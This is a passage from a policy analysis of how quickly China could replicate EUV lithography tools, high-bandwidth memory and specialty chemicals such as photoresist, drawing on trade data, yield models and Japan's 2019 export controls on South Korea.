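AI Futures Project compares China's prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, and an analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* places it a little earlier. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not sell chips made with its EUV machines until 2019. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters he would see meaningful progress if the light source had enough power, was reliable, and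 did not cause too much contamination. Reuters' sources gave no figures for power, reliability, or contamination.

### Light sources from start-ups

Other Chinese groups have shown or announced parts of an EUV machine. Langdao Silex, a company founded in 2024 by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited a light source at a Shanghai industry fair in October 2026. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous operation. Nobody outside the company has verified either figure, and Langdao did not switch the source on at the fair.

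Langdao's own specifications support the earlier suspicion that it measured the 15 watts at the plasma. Tom's Hardware reports that a little over 2 percent of the drive laser's 1,000 watts becomes EUV light, which is slightly more than 20 watts. For 15 watts to reach the intermediate focus, about three-quarters of that light would have to get there, which is unlikely because only about a fifth did in Cymer's 2017 design. Langdao's laser is also only about one-twentieth as powerful as Cymer's.

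Langdao says that 90 percent of the components are Chinese, but doesn't say whether that is by number or by value. Its staff told the US-based Chinese newspaper 世界新聞網 (*打破壟斷*) that the remaining 10 percent are mainly key parts that it has trouble importing. Chinese firms can make these too, but their versions are less stable. The staff expect mass production of the low-power source in three to five years. That source would not be suitable for a production scanner, but it could help Chinese firms develop resists and inspect masks.

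A second start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026, mainly from the Singaporean fund Vertex Ventures. Its founder, Zhai Tianqi, says the company has built China's first engineering prototype of a laser-plasma EUV source, according to the Russian-language report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Langdao had shown its own prototype the month before, so "first" depends on what counts as an engineering prototype. EUVIC's design is meant to replace ASML's carbon dioxide lasers with solid-state lasers and its one large collector with many small mirror segments, and to use wider nozzles that should clog less often with tin. Zhai, too, says the prototype is already good enough for finding chip defects and developing resists.

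SiCarrier has chosen another method, in which a laser triggers an electrical discharge that makes the plasma. At a Shenzhen chip fair in 2026, it exhibited no EUV machine and, at most, small models.

The people who make such announcements have reasons to make them sound impressive. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, says that state-backed projects face pressure to show results and that a prototype can attract money. Langdao's staff said they wanted to give the market confidence. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* reports similar behavior by local governments. Hangzhou's government presented a machine that writes circuits with an electron beam as a milestone, although such machines draw point by point and are far too slow for mass production.

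The teams running the projects with the most state support, by contrast, disclose almost nothing. Public announcements are a poor guide to the Chinese effort because they exaggerate the small companies' progress and leave out whatever Huawei and Aishengna have achieved since the last leak.

### SMIC's 7 nm chips

SMIC made its 7 nm chips on immersion lithography machines that it had bought from ASML before the export controls took effect, as CSIS points out. The chips therefore don't prove that China has overcome the controls, though people often cite them as proof. Chinese companies imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

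SMIC did reproduce the difficult process of making 7 nm chips. With help from managers and engineers who had come from TSMC and Samsung, it worked out the sequence of steps, the multipatterning and the settings for hundreds of tools. TSMC had started 7 nm production in 2018, also with immersion DUV, and SMIC was selling such chips four years later. Reproducing a rival's process on the same kind of machine took far less time than building the machine.

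But SMIC still relies on ASML. The proposed MATCH Act would forbid servicing as well as sales, so it could disrupt existing production lines. A Chinese machine that prints the critical layers of a 7 nm chip in commercial production would be better evidence that China has replicated lithography. AI Futures Project argues that outsiders should pay more attention to whether chipmakers adopt such machines than to toolmakers' announcements.

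### Etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection

China's toolmakers have done much better outside lithography. The largest, Naura of Beijing, makes etching, deposition and cleaning tools, while AMEC of Shanghai specialises in etching. Naura had revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025 and ranked seventh among the world's equipment makers, according to research that 中财网 cites. According to the same research, China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, or 36.5 percent of the world total, and 13.6 percent of China's spending went to domestic toolmakers.

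These figures are hard to reconcile. A share of 13.6 percent comes to about $6.7 billion, and Naura's revenue alone would make up three-quarters of that, leaving the rest for AMEC and dozens of smaller firms. Naura's total probably includes other products, or the researchers counted domestic tools narrowly.

Shares for single types of tool are more informative. In 2024 Chinese companies had 11 percent of the world market for dry etching tools and 7 percent for deposition tools, according to the CSET figures given earlier. If they sold nearly all of these tools at home, and China bought about 36.5 percent of the world's tools of each type, they would have supplied roughly 30 percent of the etching tools and 19 percent of the deposition tools that Chinese fabs bought. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different years and assumes that China's share of world purchases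 is the same for every type of tool. Tom's Hardware gives a similar figure for lithography, around 18 percent, but Chinese lithography machines have gone mostly into packaging.

Inspection and measurement have lagged, along with lithography. As early as 2021 CSET named these as the areas where Chinese toolmakers were weakest.

| Tool | Milestone by November 2026 | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
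| Etching, deposition, cleaning | High-volume manufacturing, except for the most demanding steps | Sales and market shares |
| i-line and KrF lithography | High-volume manufacturing, if SMEE's account is right | Some i-line sales; otherwise company claims |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Pilot production | Unnamed sources |
| Complete EUV machine | Prototype with foreign parts | Unnamed sources |
| EUV light sources from start-ups | Prototype of one component | Company claims |

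### Why some tools moved faster than others

A chipmaker can try out a new Chinese etching or cleaning tool at little risk. Making a chip takes many such steps, some much easier than others, so it can put the new tool on an easy step, next to a foreign tool doing the same work, and compare the wafers. If the results are good, the toolmaker earns money and can move on to harder steps. Chinese firms have not yet mastered the hardest steps, such as atomic layer deposition.

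Lithography machines are harder to try out because their work has to line up with that of every other lithography machine in the fab. One inaccurate machine can spoil a wafer after weeks of processing. When a wafer is faulty, engineers also have to work out whether the lithography machine or another step caused the fault, and AI Futures Project suspects that Chinese chipmakers have less experience of this than TSMC does. Some lithography layers are easier, and SMEE is now trying to supply machines for them, but even these machines need precise lenses and stages.

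Lithography also requires a different kind of precision from deposition and etching. Film thickness and etch depth depend largely on gases, temperature, power and time, which engineers can adjust until the result is even across the wafer. A lithography machine has to place a pattern within a few nanometres of the right spot while the wafer and mask are moving, and adjusting its settings cannot make up for a poor lens or an unsteady stage.

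When export controls made foreign etching and deposition tools harder to get, Chinese chipmakers bought domestic ones in large numbers. But they could still buy lithography machines from ASML, which made about 16 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2026. AI Futures Project argues that an ASML machine is overwhelmingly the best choice for any fab that can get one, because it gives higher yields and more wafers. The Chinese lithography company SMEE therefore had few customers to learn from. By contrast, TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML while its EUV machines were still unprofitable, and a TSMC manager described TSMC's and ASML's engineers as "one team".

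A complete ban on ASML's sales would force Chinese chipmakers to work with Aishengna, which might speed up Chinese lithography if a lack of customers were the main obstacle. But Bernstein found that complexity predicts China's progress better than the controls do, which suggests that the effect would be limited. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are apparently already willing to test the new machines, so the next few years should show how much a lack of customers has held back Chinese lithography.

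Parts are also easier to buy for etching tools than for EUV machines. Makers of etching tools can buy many of their pumps, valves and power supplies from several companies, whereas ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the EUV optics works exclusively with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. ASML bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013. Many of the Chinese firms and institutes that would have to replace these suppliers come from academic research and have little experience of commercial production.

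Inspection is harder to explain, because a fab can easily place a new inspection tool next to an existing one, and the tool never changes the wafer. But the tool has to find very small, rare faults at high speed, which takes excellent optics and software. Its makers also need many examples of real faults from advanced production lines, which KLA has collected from its customers for decades. A fab may not notice the faults that a poor tool misses, so it has a strong reason to stay with the supplier it knows.

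### State money and coordination

Lack of money does not explain the slow progress in lithography. Lithography is a target of the third phase of the state chip fund, worth $47.5 billion. CSIS also mentions an announcement of $43 billion for EUV alone, but the two amounts are so close that they may partly describe the same money. CSET judged in 2021 that the subsidies probably exceeded what the young toolmaking industry could use efficiently. CSIS similarly argues that generous state funding leads to duplicated projects and keeps some technically hopeless ones alive.

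The government now seems to be concentrating the work in fewer organizations. Aishengna has brought rival teams together, and Huawei backs important lithography suppliers and connects them with SMIC and other chipmakers, according to *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026). This should give engineers better access to production lines, which SMEE lacked for most of its history. It also means one bad design decision could set back the whole effort.

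Leading figures in China's chip industry do not claim to be close to ASML. In an article in the journal *Science & Technology Review*, prominent academics and executives of Naura, YMTC and other firms called creating a Chinese ASML an urgent task. They proposed consolidating a domestically controlled production chain at 28 nm, making 14 nm production stable, and completing a 7 nm trial line that uses only Chinese equipment. AI Futures Project reads these proposals as a hint of what the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, might aim for.

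## How quickly can high-bandwidth memory be reproduced?

HBM looks easier to replicate than EUV lithography. A stack consists mostly of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and China's CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. CXMT still has to master stacking eight or more DRAM dies and getting most of the stacks to work. The United States has less catching up to do because Micron already sells HBM, so the question is mainly about China.

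### From memory wafer to finished stack

HBM is fast because it moves data along many lines at once. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that earned most of the industry's HBM revenue in mid-2026, has 1,024 data lines that carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second each, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Dividing by eight to turn bits into bytes gives a maximum bandwidth of

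1,024 × 9.6 / 8 ≈ 1,229 gigabytes per second.

The much older HBM2 has as many lines, but each carries only 2 to 3.2 billion bits a second, so a stack reaches 256 to 410 gigabytes a second. HBM2E and HBM3 came in between. HBM4, the newest generation on sale, has twice as many lines.

According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a DRAM factory needs extra tools to make HBM, which etch narrow holes into the wafer and fill them with metal. The filled holes, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry data and power up the stack of memory chips. They are 3 to 5 microns wide and take up space, which is one reason SK Hynix's HBM3 holds only about half as many bits per square millimetre as its ordinary DRAM. The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds down the back until the TSVs show, and adds tiny solder bumps to both sides.

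After testing the dies and cutting them apart, the manufacturer stacks them on a base die, which passes signals between the memory and the processor. The stack has to be as tall as the processor next to it. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* reports that JEDEC, the industry's standards body, raised the height limit from 720 to 775 microns for HBM4. With twelve memory dies and a base die, that leaves less than 60 microns for each layer, including the solder. With sixteen memory dies, it leaves about 46.

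Finally, a packaging company mounts the memory stack beside the processor on an interposer, a thin plate with more than 1,000 fine wires connecting the two.

### Three ways to bond the dies

Samsung and Micron use a method called TC-NCF, in which they put a film between the dies and use a thermocompression bonder to press and heat each die in turn. The pressure keeps thin dies flat but can damage the bumps, and bonding one die at a time is slow.

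SK Hynix instead melts the solder in the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound (MR-MUF). This is faster, and TrendForce (2025) says the compound conducts heat about twice as well as the film. But the dies warp more easily, and Zakaria, in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, explains that SK Hynix dealt with this by temporarily bonding them first.

Hybrid bonding would join copper pads directly, without solder, leaving room for more dies. TrendForce expects it to improve yields, but Patel and colleagues say acceptable yields are very hard to achieve even with two layers. Manufacturers kept solder bumps for HBM4 once JEDEC allowed taller stacks, which supports the more cautious view.

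| Method | Users in HBM | Main tools | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC-NCF | Samsung, Micron | Thermocompression bonders | Speed, heat, damaged bumps |
| MR-MUF | SK Hynix, reportedly CXMT | Bonders for the temporary step, ovens, moulding presses | Warping, the right moulding compound |
| Hybrid bonding | Nobody in volume | Hybrid bonders, polishing tools | Yield and cost |

Even SK Hynix depends on a specialist for its bonders. Hanmi, a South Korean company, was its only supplier until SK Hynix ordered some from a rival, Hanwha. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers in protest. Patel and colleagues estimated that without them, SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping HBM within months, or even weeks. Hanwha had not yet delivered, and bonders from a third company, ASMPT, did not work for SK Hynix's twelve-high stacks.

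Chinese companies can still buy bonders abroad, because US export controls do not cover them. The controls do cover tools for filling TSVs and some tools for etching them, but China's AMEC and Naura sell TSV etchers. Naura also presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* mentions several Chinese firms developing tools to assemble HBM. CXMT's main problem with bonding is getting good results from the machines.

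### Why small losses multiply

Suppose that a stack of n memory dies works only if every die is good and every bond holds. If each die-and-bond step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the yield is

Y = pⁿ.

If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a twelve-high stack works about 89 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step, that falls to about 69 percent. If 99 percent of the bonds hold, a 2 percent rate of faulty dies is enough to cause this drop, since the success rate per step is then 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97 percent.

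One bad die can ruin a stack with eleven good ones, so manufacturers test the dies before stacking them. Real stacks have lower yields than the formula predicts. Patel and colleagues explain that several dies can each have an acceptable tilt, but the tilts add up until the total is too large near the top of the stack.

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that 35 percent of the dies for CXMT's eight-high HBM3 are good and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly. The overall yield is then about 25 percent. A 70 percent survival rate over eight steps implies about 95.6 percent per step. At that rate, only 59 percent of twelve-high stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to about 21 percent.

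In Wang and colleagues' model, defective dies lower CXMT's yield more than stacking failures do, although they call stacking the company's main obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield only to 35 percent. If 85 percent of the dies were good, which is normal for mature production of ordinary DRAM on a comparable node, the overall yield would be about 60 percent even without better stacking. HBM dies are larger and have to meet stricter requirements, so CXMT may not reach 85 percent.

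### Heat, warping and testing

DRAM works poorly when hot, and a stack traps heat next to a processor that produces a lot of it. Data centre operators have found that HBM failures are the most common cause of AI processor failures. Getting power to the top of the stack is also difficult. For HBM3E, SK Hynix rearranged its dies to fit almost six times as many TSVs, which cut one of the voltage losses by up to 75 percent.

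SK Hynix developed its moulding compound over several years with the Japanese company NAMICS, which supplies it exclusively. CXMT may be buying from a Chinese firm, Huahai Chengke, though Zakaria could not confirm this. He expects the two companies to need years of joint work to reach a high yield, because the compound has to suit the rest of the manufacturer's process.

Faults inside a finished stack are hard to see, so manufacturers look for gaps with acoustic microscopes and keep records that link every die to its original wafer, earlier tests and alignment during bonding. When a stack fails, engineers can use these records to find the step that caused the failure. CXMT can buy the microscopes, but it has to build up the records by making stacks.

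### How long the leaders took

In the mid-2000s, the American chip designer AMD began the work that led to HBM. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) dates the first HBM chip, which SK Hynix developed with AMD, to December 2013 and volume production to 2015. Korean firms introduced HBM2 in 2016 and were selling HBM4, four generations later, by 2026.

A strong DRAM maker can skip a generation of high-bandwidth memory, as Micron did. It went straight to HBM3E without offering standard HBM3, after concentrating on through-silicon vias (TSVs) and power delivery.

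Samsung, the largest DRAM maker by revenue in 2025, had more trouble. Reuters reported in May 2024 that its HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption, which Samsung denied. Its twelve-high HBM3E reportedly did not qualify until September 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote in the summer of 2025 that Samsung's HBM yields were worse than those of SK Hynix and Micron. Samsung had money, advanced factories and decades of experience with DRAM, so it was probably delayed by what it still had to learn about HBM. It has since recovered, and earned a third of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

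### CXMT's samples and trial runs

CXMT, a DRAM maker that started in 2016, made its first annual profit in 2025. The city of Hefei kept investing through the years of losses. CXMT's leaders have said that they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of technical documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German manufacturer. The company also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, a senior Qimonda engineer who knew which of the old designs were worth keeping. Dozens of Korean engineers have reportedly worked at CXMT as well.

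CXMT's progress in HBM has been faster, but not as fast as the headlines suggest. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a report that the company had begun mass production, with unknown yields. But a year later, Patel and colleagues dated the start of mass production to the first half of 2025.

DIGITIMES reported that CXMT sent HBM3 samples to Huawei in late 2025 and planned mass production for 2026. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* then cited industry insiders who thought mass production was unlikely within the year. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues believed CXMT was still struggling to make eight-high HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E.

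CXMT has since given HBM3E samples to Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. The Information reported that CXMT had started risk production, a small run before the process is fully qualified. Sources told Reuters that limited production would begin within two months, with a yield of 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, The Standard). One source said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. If both companies measure yield the same way, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each one it can sell.

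| Generation | Samples | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | Reported | Reported in 2024, scale unclear |
| HBM3 | Late 2025 | Planned for 2026, not reached |
| HBM3E | 2026 | Planned for 2027 |

Tom's Hardware's review *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published after CXMT's quarterly results of 30 October, concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. HBM3E is in pilot production.

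SK Hynix and Samsung began commercial production of HBM3E in 2024, about two years before CXMT's first run, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. That figure understates CXMT's lag because it compares the Korean companies' commercial production with a trial run. If CXMT reaches volume production in 2027, the gap will be about three years, at the low end of the three to five years estimated by people familiar with the company.

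CXMT has also had little commercial reason to hurry. Ordinary DRAM currently earns it higher margins than HBM and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect government pressure to help raise that to 100,000 by 2028, or 12 percent of the world's HBM wafers. Epoch AI estimates that even then, Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese manufacturers, down from 73 times in 2026.

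### Huawei's memory and the December 2024 controls

The United States announced a ban on HBM sales to China in December 2024, but the ban took effect a month later. In that month, Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million stacks from Samsung, adding to the 6 million they had already stockpiled. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so the total of 13 million was enough for about 1.6 million processors. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

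The ban did not cover stacks already attached to a chip. Some Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this by loosely attaching Samsung's HBM to simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. Grunewald and Akula cite SemiAnalysis's judgement that this trade had stopped. Wang and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis a few months later, believed that Chinese firms were still getting HBM3 through third countries.

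The controls have restricted China's supply of HBM more than they have restricted CXMT's ability to learn to make it. After Japanese lobbying, the US government left CXMT off its main trade blacklist. One analysis cited by Grunewald and Akula suggests that CXMT has enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. The shortage has also given CXMT a reason to sell HBM that would otherwise be too expensive. Reuters' sources say unofficial imports can cost several times the normal price.

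Huawei says it has developed its own HBM, but does not name the manufacturer. Its Ascend 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM. Epoch AI thinks the chip probably uses a slower kind of memory, partly because a purported photograph of it shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, will need HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

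Later generations will be harder for China. Zakaria thinks that CXMT can make DRAM good enough for HBM4 by multipatterning on immersion DUV machines, but that HBM4E would be difficult without EUV. The fastest base dies also need advanced logic processes, which SMIC has trouble running at good yields.

### What simulation can settle and what needs wafers

Engineers can do much of the design work on a computer. They can compare TSV layouts, calculate how heat and power move through a stack, and check the circuits of the base die before anyone makes a wafer. They can also simulate warping, but the results are only as accurate as their measurements of the properties of their own films, solder and moulding compound.

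Grinding wafers without cracking them, filling TSVs without gaps and finding the right temperatures for bonding all take repeated physical runs. So does improving the DRAM itself. CXMT is reportedly struggling to introduce faster transistors with high-κ metal gates. Zakaria thinks CXMT can get the tools, but it has to find a sequence of steps that does not overheat the memory cells.

Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to turn a new wafer into a finished AI chip. A team that waited for the final result before each change could complete only two full attempts a year. Factories learn faster by testing many variations at once and practising on dummy dies. AI could help choose which settings to try next, but the customer could still not run qualification tests until the memory stacks were finished.

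## How quickly can specialty chemicals be reproduced?

How quickly a country can reproduce a specialty chemical depends on the chemical. After Japan tightened its exports in July 2019, South Korea replaced most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about a year. Three years later, it still got 77 percent of its imported photoresist from Japan. China has worked on photoresists for well over a decade and makes almost none of the advanced kinds it uses.

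### What the chemicals do

In the most common kind of photoresist, light makes the exposed parts of the film soluble, and a liquid developer washes them away. The remaining film protects the material underneath during etching.

Hydrogen fluoride removes silicon dioxide, the glassy layer that forms on silicon. Fabs use it as a gas for etching and dissolve it in water to make an acid for etching and cleaning.

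A mask blank is the plate on which a mask maker writes the circuit pattern. For EUV, it is glass that barely expands when warm, coated to act as a mirror. The scanner shrinks the pattern fourfold, so a flaw 60 nanometres wide on the blank prints about 15 nanometres wide, as wide as the finest line a standard EUV machine can make. The flaw prints again at every exposure, dozens of times per wafer.

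The best suppliers keep impurities down to parts per trillion. A kilogram of cleaning acid with one part per trillion of iron by weight contains about 11 trillion iron atoms. If all of them stuck to one side of a wafer as the acid flowed over it, there would be one iron atom for every 45,000 silicon atoms on the surface. At one part per billion, there would be one for every 45. Most of the iron would rinse away, but a wafer goes through many cleaning steps, and stray metal atoms make transistors leak current.

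### What is in a photoresist

Resists for KrF and ArF light, and many for EUV, have four main ingredients. A resin forms the film, a photoacid generator releases acid when light hits it, a quencher neutralises stray acid, and a solvent keeps the mixture liquid until it is on the wafer. After exposure, the fab bakes the wafer, and the heat lets each acid molecule move through the resin and trigger many reactions that make the resin soluble. This multiplies the effect of the light, so a weak exposure is enough.

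Chemists want a resist that prints fine lines, leaves smooth edges and needs little light, but improving one of these usually worsens another. A longer bake makes the resist more sensitive, but the acid spreads further and blurs the lines. More quencher keeps the lines sharp but uses up acid, so the resist needs more light. Less light makes the edges rougher, because the photons land less evenly. Engineers often compare resists with a single number:

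Z = R³ × L² × D

Here R is half the distance from one line to the next, L is the roughness of the edges and D is the dose of light. A lower Z is better. As a rough rule, changing the bake or the dose trades these qualities against each other but leaves Z about the same, so lowering Z takes better chemistry. If Z and the line spacing stay the same, cutting the roughness by a third takes (3/2)², or 2.25, times the dose, and the machine needs 2.25 times as long to expose each wafer.

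### Why a known formula is not enough

A rival can learn roughly what a resist contains from patents and laboratory analysis, but it still has to remove metals and particles from every ingredient and make resin whose molecules have nearly the same length in each batch. In early 2019 TSMC found a foreign polymer in a batch of resist from an established supplier, and said the damaged wafers would cut its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million. The world market for chip photoresists is only about $3.3 billion a year, according to Huxiu's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. Chipmakers therefore have little reason to risk a bad batch for a cheaper resist.

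Resists also give off molecules during exposure (outgassing), which can settle on the mirrors in an EUV machine. As Gilli and colleagues explain, a chipmaker has to qualify a new resist together with the exposure tool and the coating, developing, etching and inspection steps around it. Suppliers formulate each resist for a particular wavelength, dose and outgassing limit. Makers of mask blanks likewise work to a flatness and defect density that suit one kind of machine.

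Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), a leading Japanese resist maker, told Taipei Times (2019) that a new resist takes up to two years to develop. Suppliers develop resists jointly with chipmakers, and according to Huxiu's commentary, the established firms have thousands of recipes that have been through production. A newcomer starts without these recipes. TrendForce reports that Korean firms need years to qualify a substitute for mass production even after they have developed it.

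### Japan's export controls of July 2019

In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used in flexible displays. The Japanese government cited lapses in Korean export controls, but news media mostly saw the move as retaliation for Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. Exports were still allowed, but Korean firms could no longer be sure of their supplies.

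Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports to other countries and its exports of similar products. This comparison helps to separate the effect of the controls from general swings in trade. In the first three months of the controls, hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 96.8 percent, while exports of the other two chemicals barely changed.

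| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2019 | 2022 | Korean production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% | High-purity liquid and gas from 2020 |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% | First mass production at the end of 2022 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% | Well advanced before the controls |

The shares come from Korean trade statistics in Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. The 2019 figures include half a year under the export controls. Other sources define the categories differently, and CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019) reports that Japan supplied 94 percent of South Korea's polyimide imports just before the controls.

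**Hydrogen fluoride.** Korean buyers first turned to Taiwan, the United States and China, so total imports hardly changed. Meanwhile, the Korean company Soulbrain finished a liquid hydrogen fluoride plant that was already under construction when the controls began. By January 2020 it could mass-produce acid of "12 nines" (99.9999999999 percent) purity, according to Moon's report on a visit by the industry minister, *Korea Achieves First Self-Reliance in 'Hydrofluoric Acid'*. SK Materials followed with the gas in mid-2020. Soulbrain, which had funding from Samsung, roughly doubled its sales from 2020 to 2022.

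Japan let the supplier Morita export liquid hydrogen fluoride again after about six months, but much of the business did not return. In 2022 South Korea imported 91 percent less of the chemical from Japan by weight than in 2018. Shipments by Stella Chemifa, Morita's main rival, fell 26 percent in the first fiscal year, according to a Nikkei report relayed by Asia Economy.

This is the fastest replacement in the Korean case, but it had two advantages that others may lack. The plant was nearly ready, and Korean firms could buy raw material and finished acid from China. ETNews reports that imports from China rose considerably as those from Japan fell, so South Korea partly replaced one foreign supplier with another.

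**Photoresist.** The controls covered only resist for EUV, which made up less than 1 percent of the customs category by weight. Imports from Japan jumped in July 2019, probably because Korean firms were stockpiling. Japan then granted licences quickly, and in December it allowed three-year licences for some buyers. Asia Economy's *The Road Ahead Still Long for So-Bu-Jang* reports that imports of EUV resist rose from 1,018 to 1,030 tonnes in the following year, but these figures must include many cheaper resists. The average price was only about $300 a kilogram, while EUV resist costs $3,500 to $4,400.

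Samsung also began to buy EUV resist from a plant in Belgium. The value of Korean resist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold, mostly because the price per kilogram rose, which fits a switch to more expensive EUV resist. The plant belongs to a joint venture between the Belgian research centre Imec and JSR, one of Japan's largest resist makers, so buying from it reduced the risk from Japanese export licences but still left Samsung dependent on a Japanese company. Jang reports in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'* that JSR later also bought Inpria, an American developer of EUV resist in which Samsung and SK Hynix had invested. The purchase put another of South Korea's alternatives under Japanese control.

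South Korea also encouraged foreign suppliers to build locally. The American company DuPont announced in January 2020 that it would make EUV resist in Cheonan, and Sumitomo Chemical of Japan announced a plant for ArF resist at its Korean subsidiary in 2021.

In June 2020, Park's *Domestic Production of EUV Photoresist Within Two Years* reported that Korean EUV resist could be ready by mid-2022. Dongjin Semichem, a Korean chemical company, did not begin mass-producing resist until the end of that year, three and a half years after the controls. By then South Korea had been subsidising research on materials, parts and equipment for two decades.

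**Fluorinated polyimide.** The controls had little visible effect. Korean companies such as Kolon Industries could already make it, and Japan kept exporting.

The case shows that a chokepoint holder can permanently lose customers by restricting a chemical that others can already purify, even if it soon changes its mind. It does not show how long Samsung could have kept its EUV lines running without Japan's resist, because Japan never stopped selling it. It also provides no evidence about mask blanks, which Japan did not restrict.

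### China's resist makers

Shanghai Aishengna's new immersion machines will need ArF resist, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for immersion ArF resist, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. AI Futures Project puts the Chinese share below 1 percent for both KrF and ArF resists. TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026) repeats this claim, citing a Chinese finance outlet.

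Industry figures for 2025 support the claim for ArF but not for KrF. The China Electronics Materials Industry Association estimates that domestic firms met about 3 percent of China's demand for KrF resist that year and less than 1 percent for ArF, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*.

| Resist | Wavelength | Share of China's demand that domestic firms meet |
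|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 436 and 365 nm | Over 20% (TrendForce) or over 30% (Huxiu) |
| KrF | 248 nm | About 3% (Báo Mới) or over 15% (Huxiu) |
| ArF | 193 nm | Under 1% (Báo Mới) |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | Still in research |

Huxiu's figure of 15 percent for KrF resist is five times the association's. Huxiu's commentary argues that Japan would not dare to cut China off, and a high share supports that argument, so the association's figure seems more reliable. The government reportedly wants China to make 40 percent of all its resist at home by 2026, and on either figure the advanced kinds look far from that level.

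The histories of individual companies also suggest slow progress. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai (2026) reports that Shanghai Sinyang has been developing resists since about 2016 and has achieved only some KrF sales. Xuzhou B&C, which has funding from Huawei's investment arm, has worked on resist materials since 2006 and began supplying ingredients to JSR, the market leader, in 2012, but this did not make it a rival to JSR. Its chairman said in March 2026 that its KrF and ArF products had passed tests at leading chipmakers, and that it aimed to mass-produce several core materials within five years. Nata claims capacity for 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year but so far reports only early orders.

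Japan could make China's shortage worse, though it is unclear how far it has tried. Báo Mới reports that Japan now requires case-by-case licences for advanced resists and has extended the review from 30 to 90 days. In the summer of 2026, rumours spread that the big Japanese suppliers had stopped taking Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist. Huxiu's commentary rejects the rumours because China imported more than 8,900 tonnes of resist from Japan from January to May, with no sudden drop. But Chinese customs data do not list ArF and EUV resists separately, and the most advanced resists weigh so little that a halt in their shipments might barely change the total.

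If the United States led in AI, it would have an easier start. DuPont is one of five companies that together hold about 85 percent of the world resist market, and Lam Research is developing an alternative resist for EUV. But TrendForce names only JSR, TOK and Shin-Etsu, all Japanese, as able to mass-produce EUV resist.

### How much AI could help

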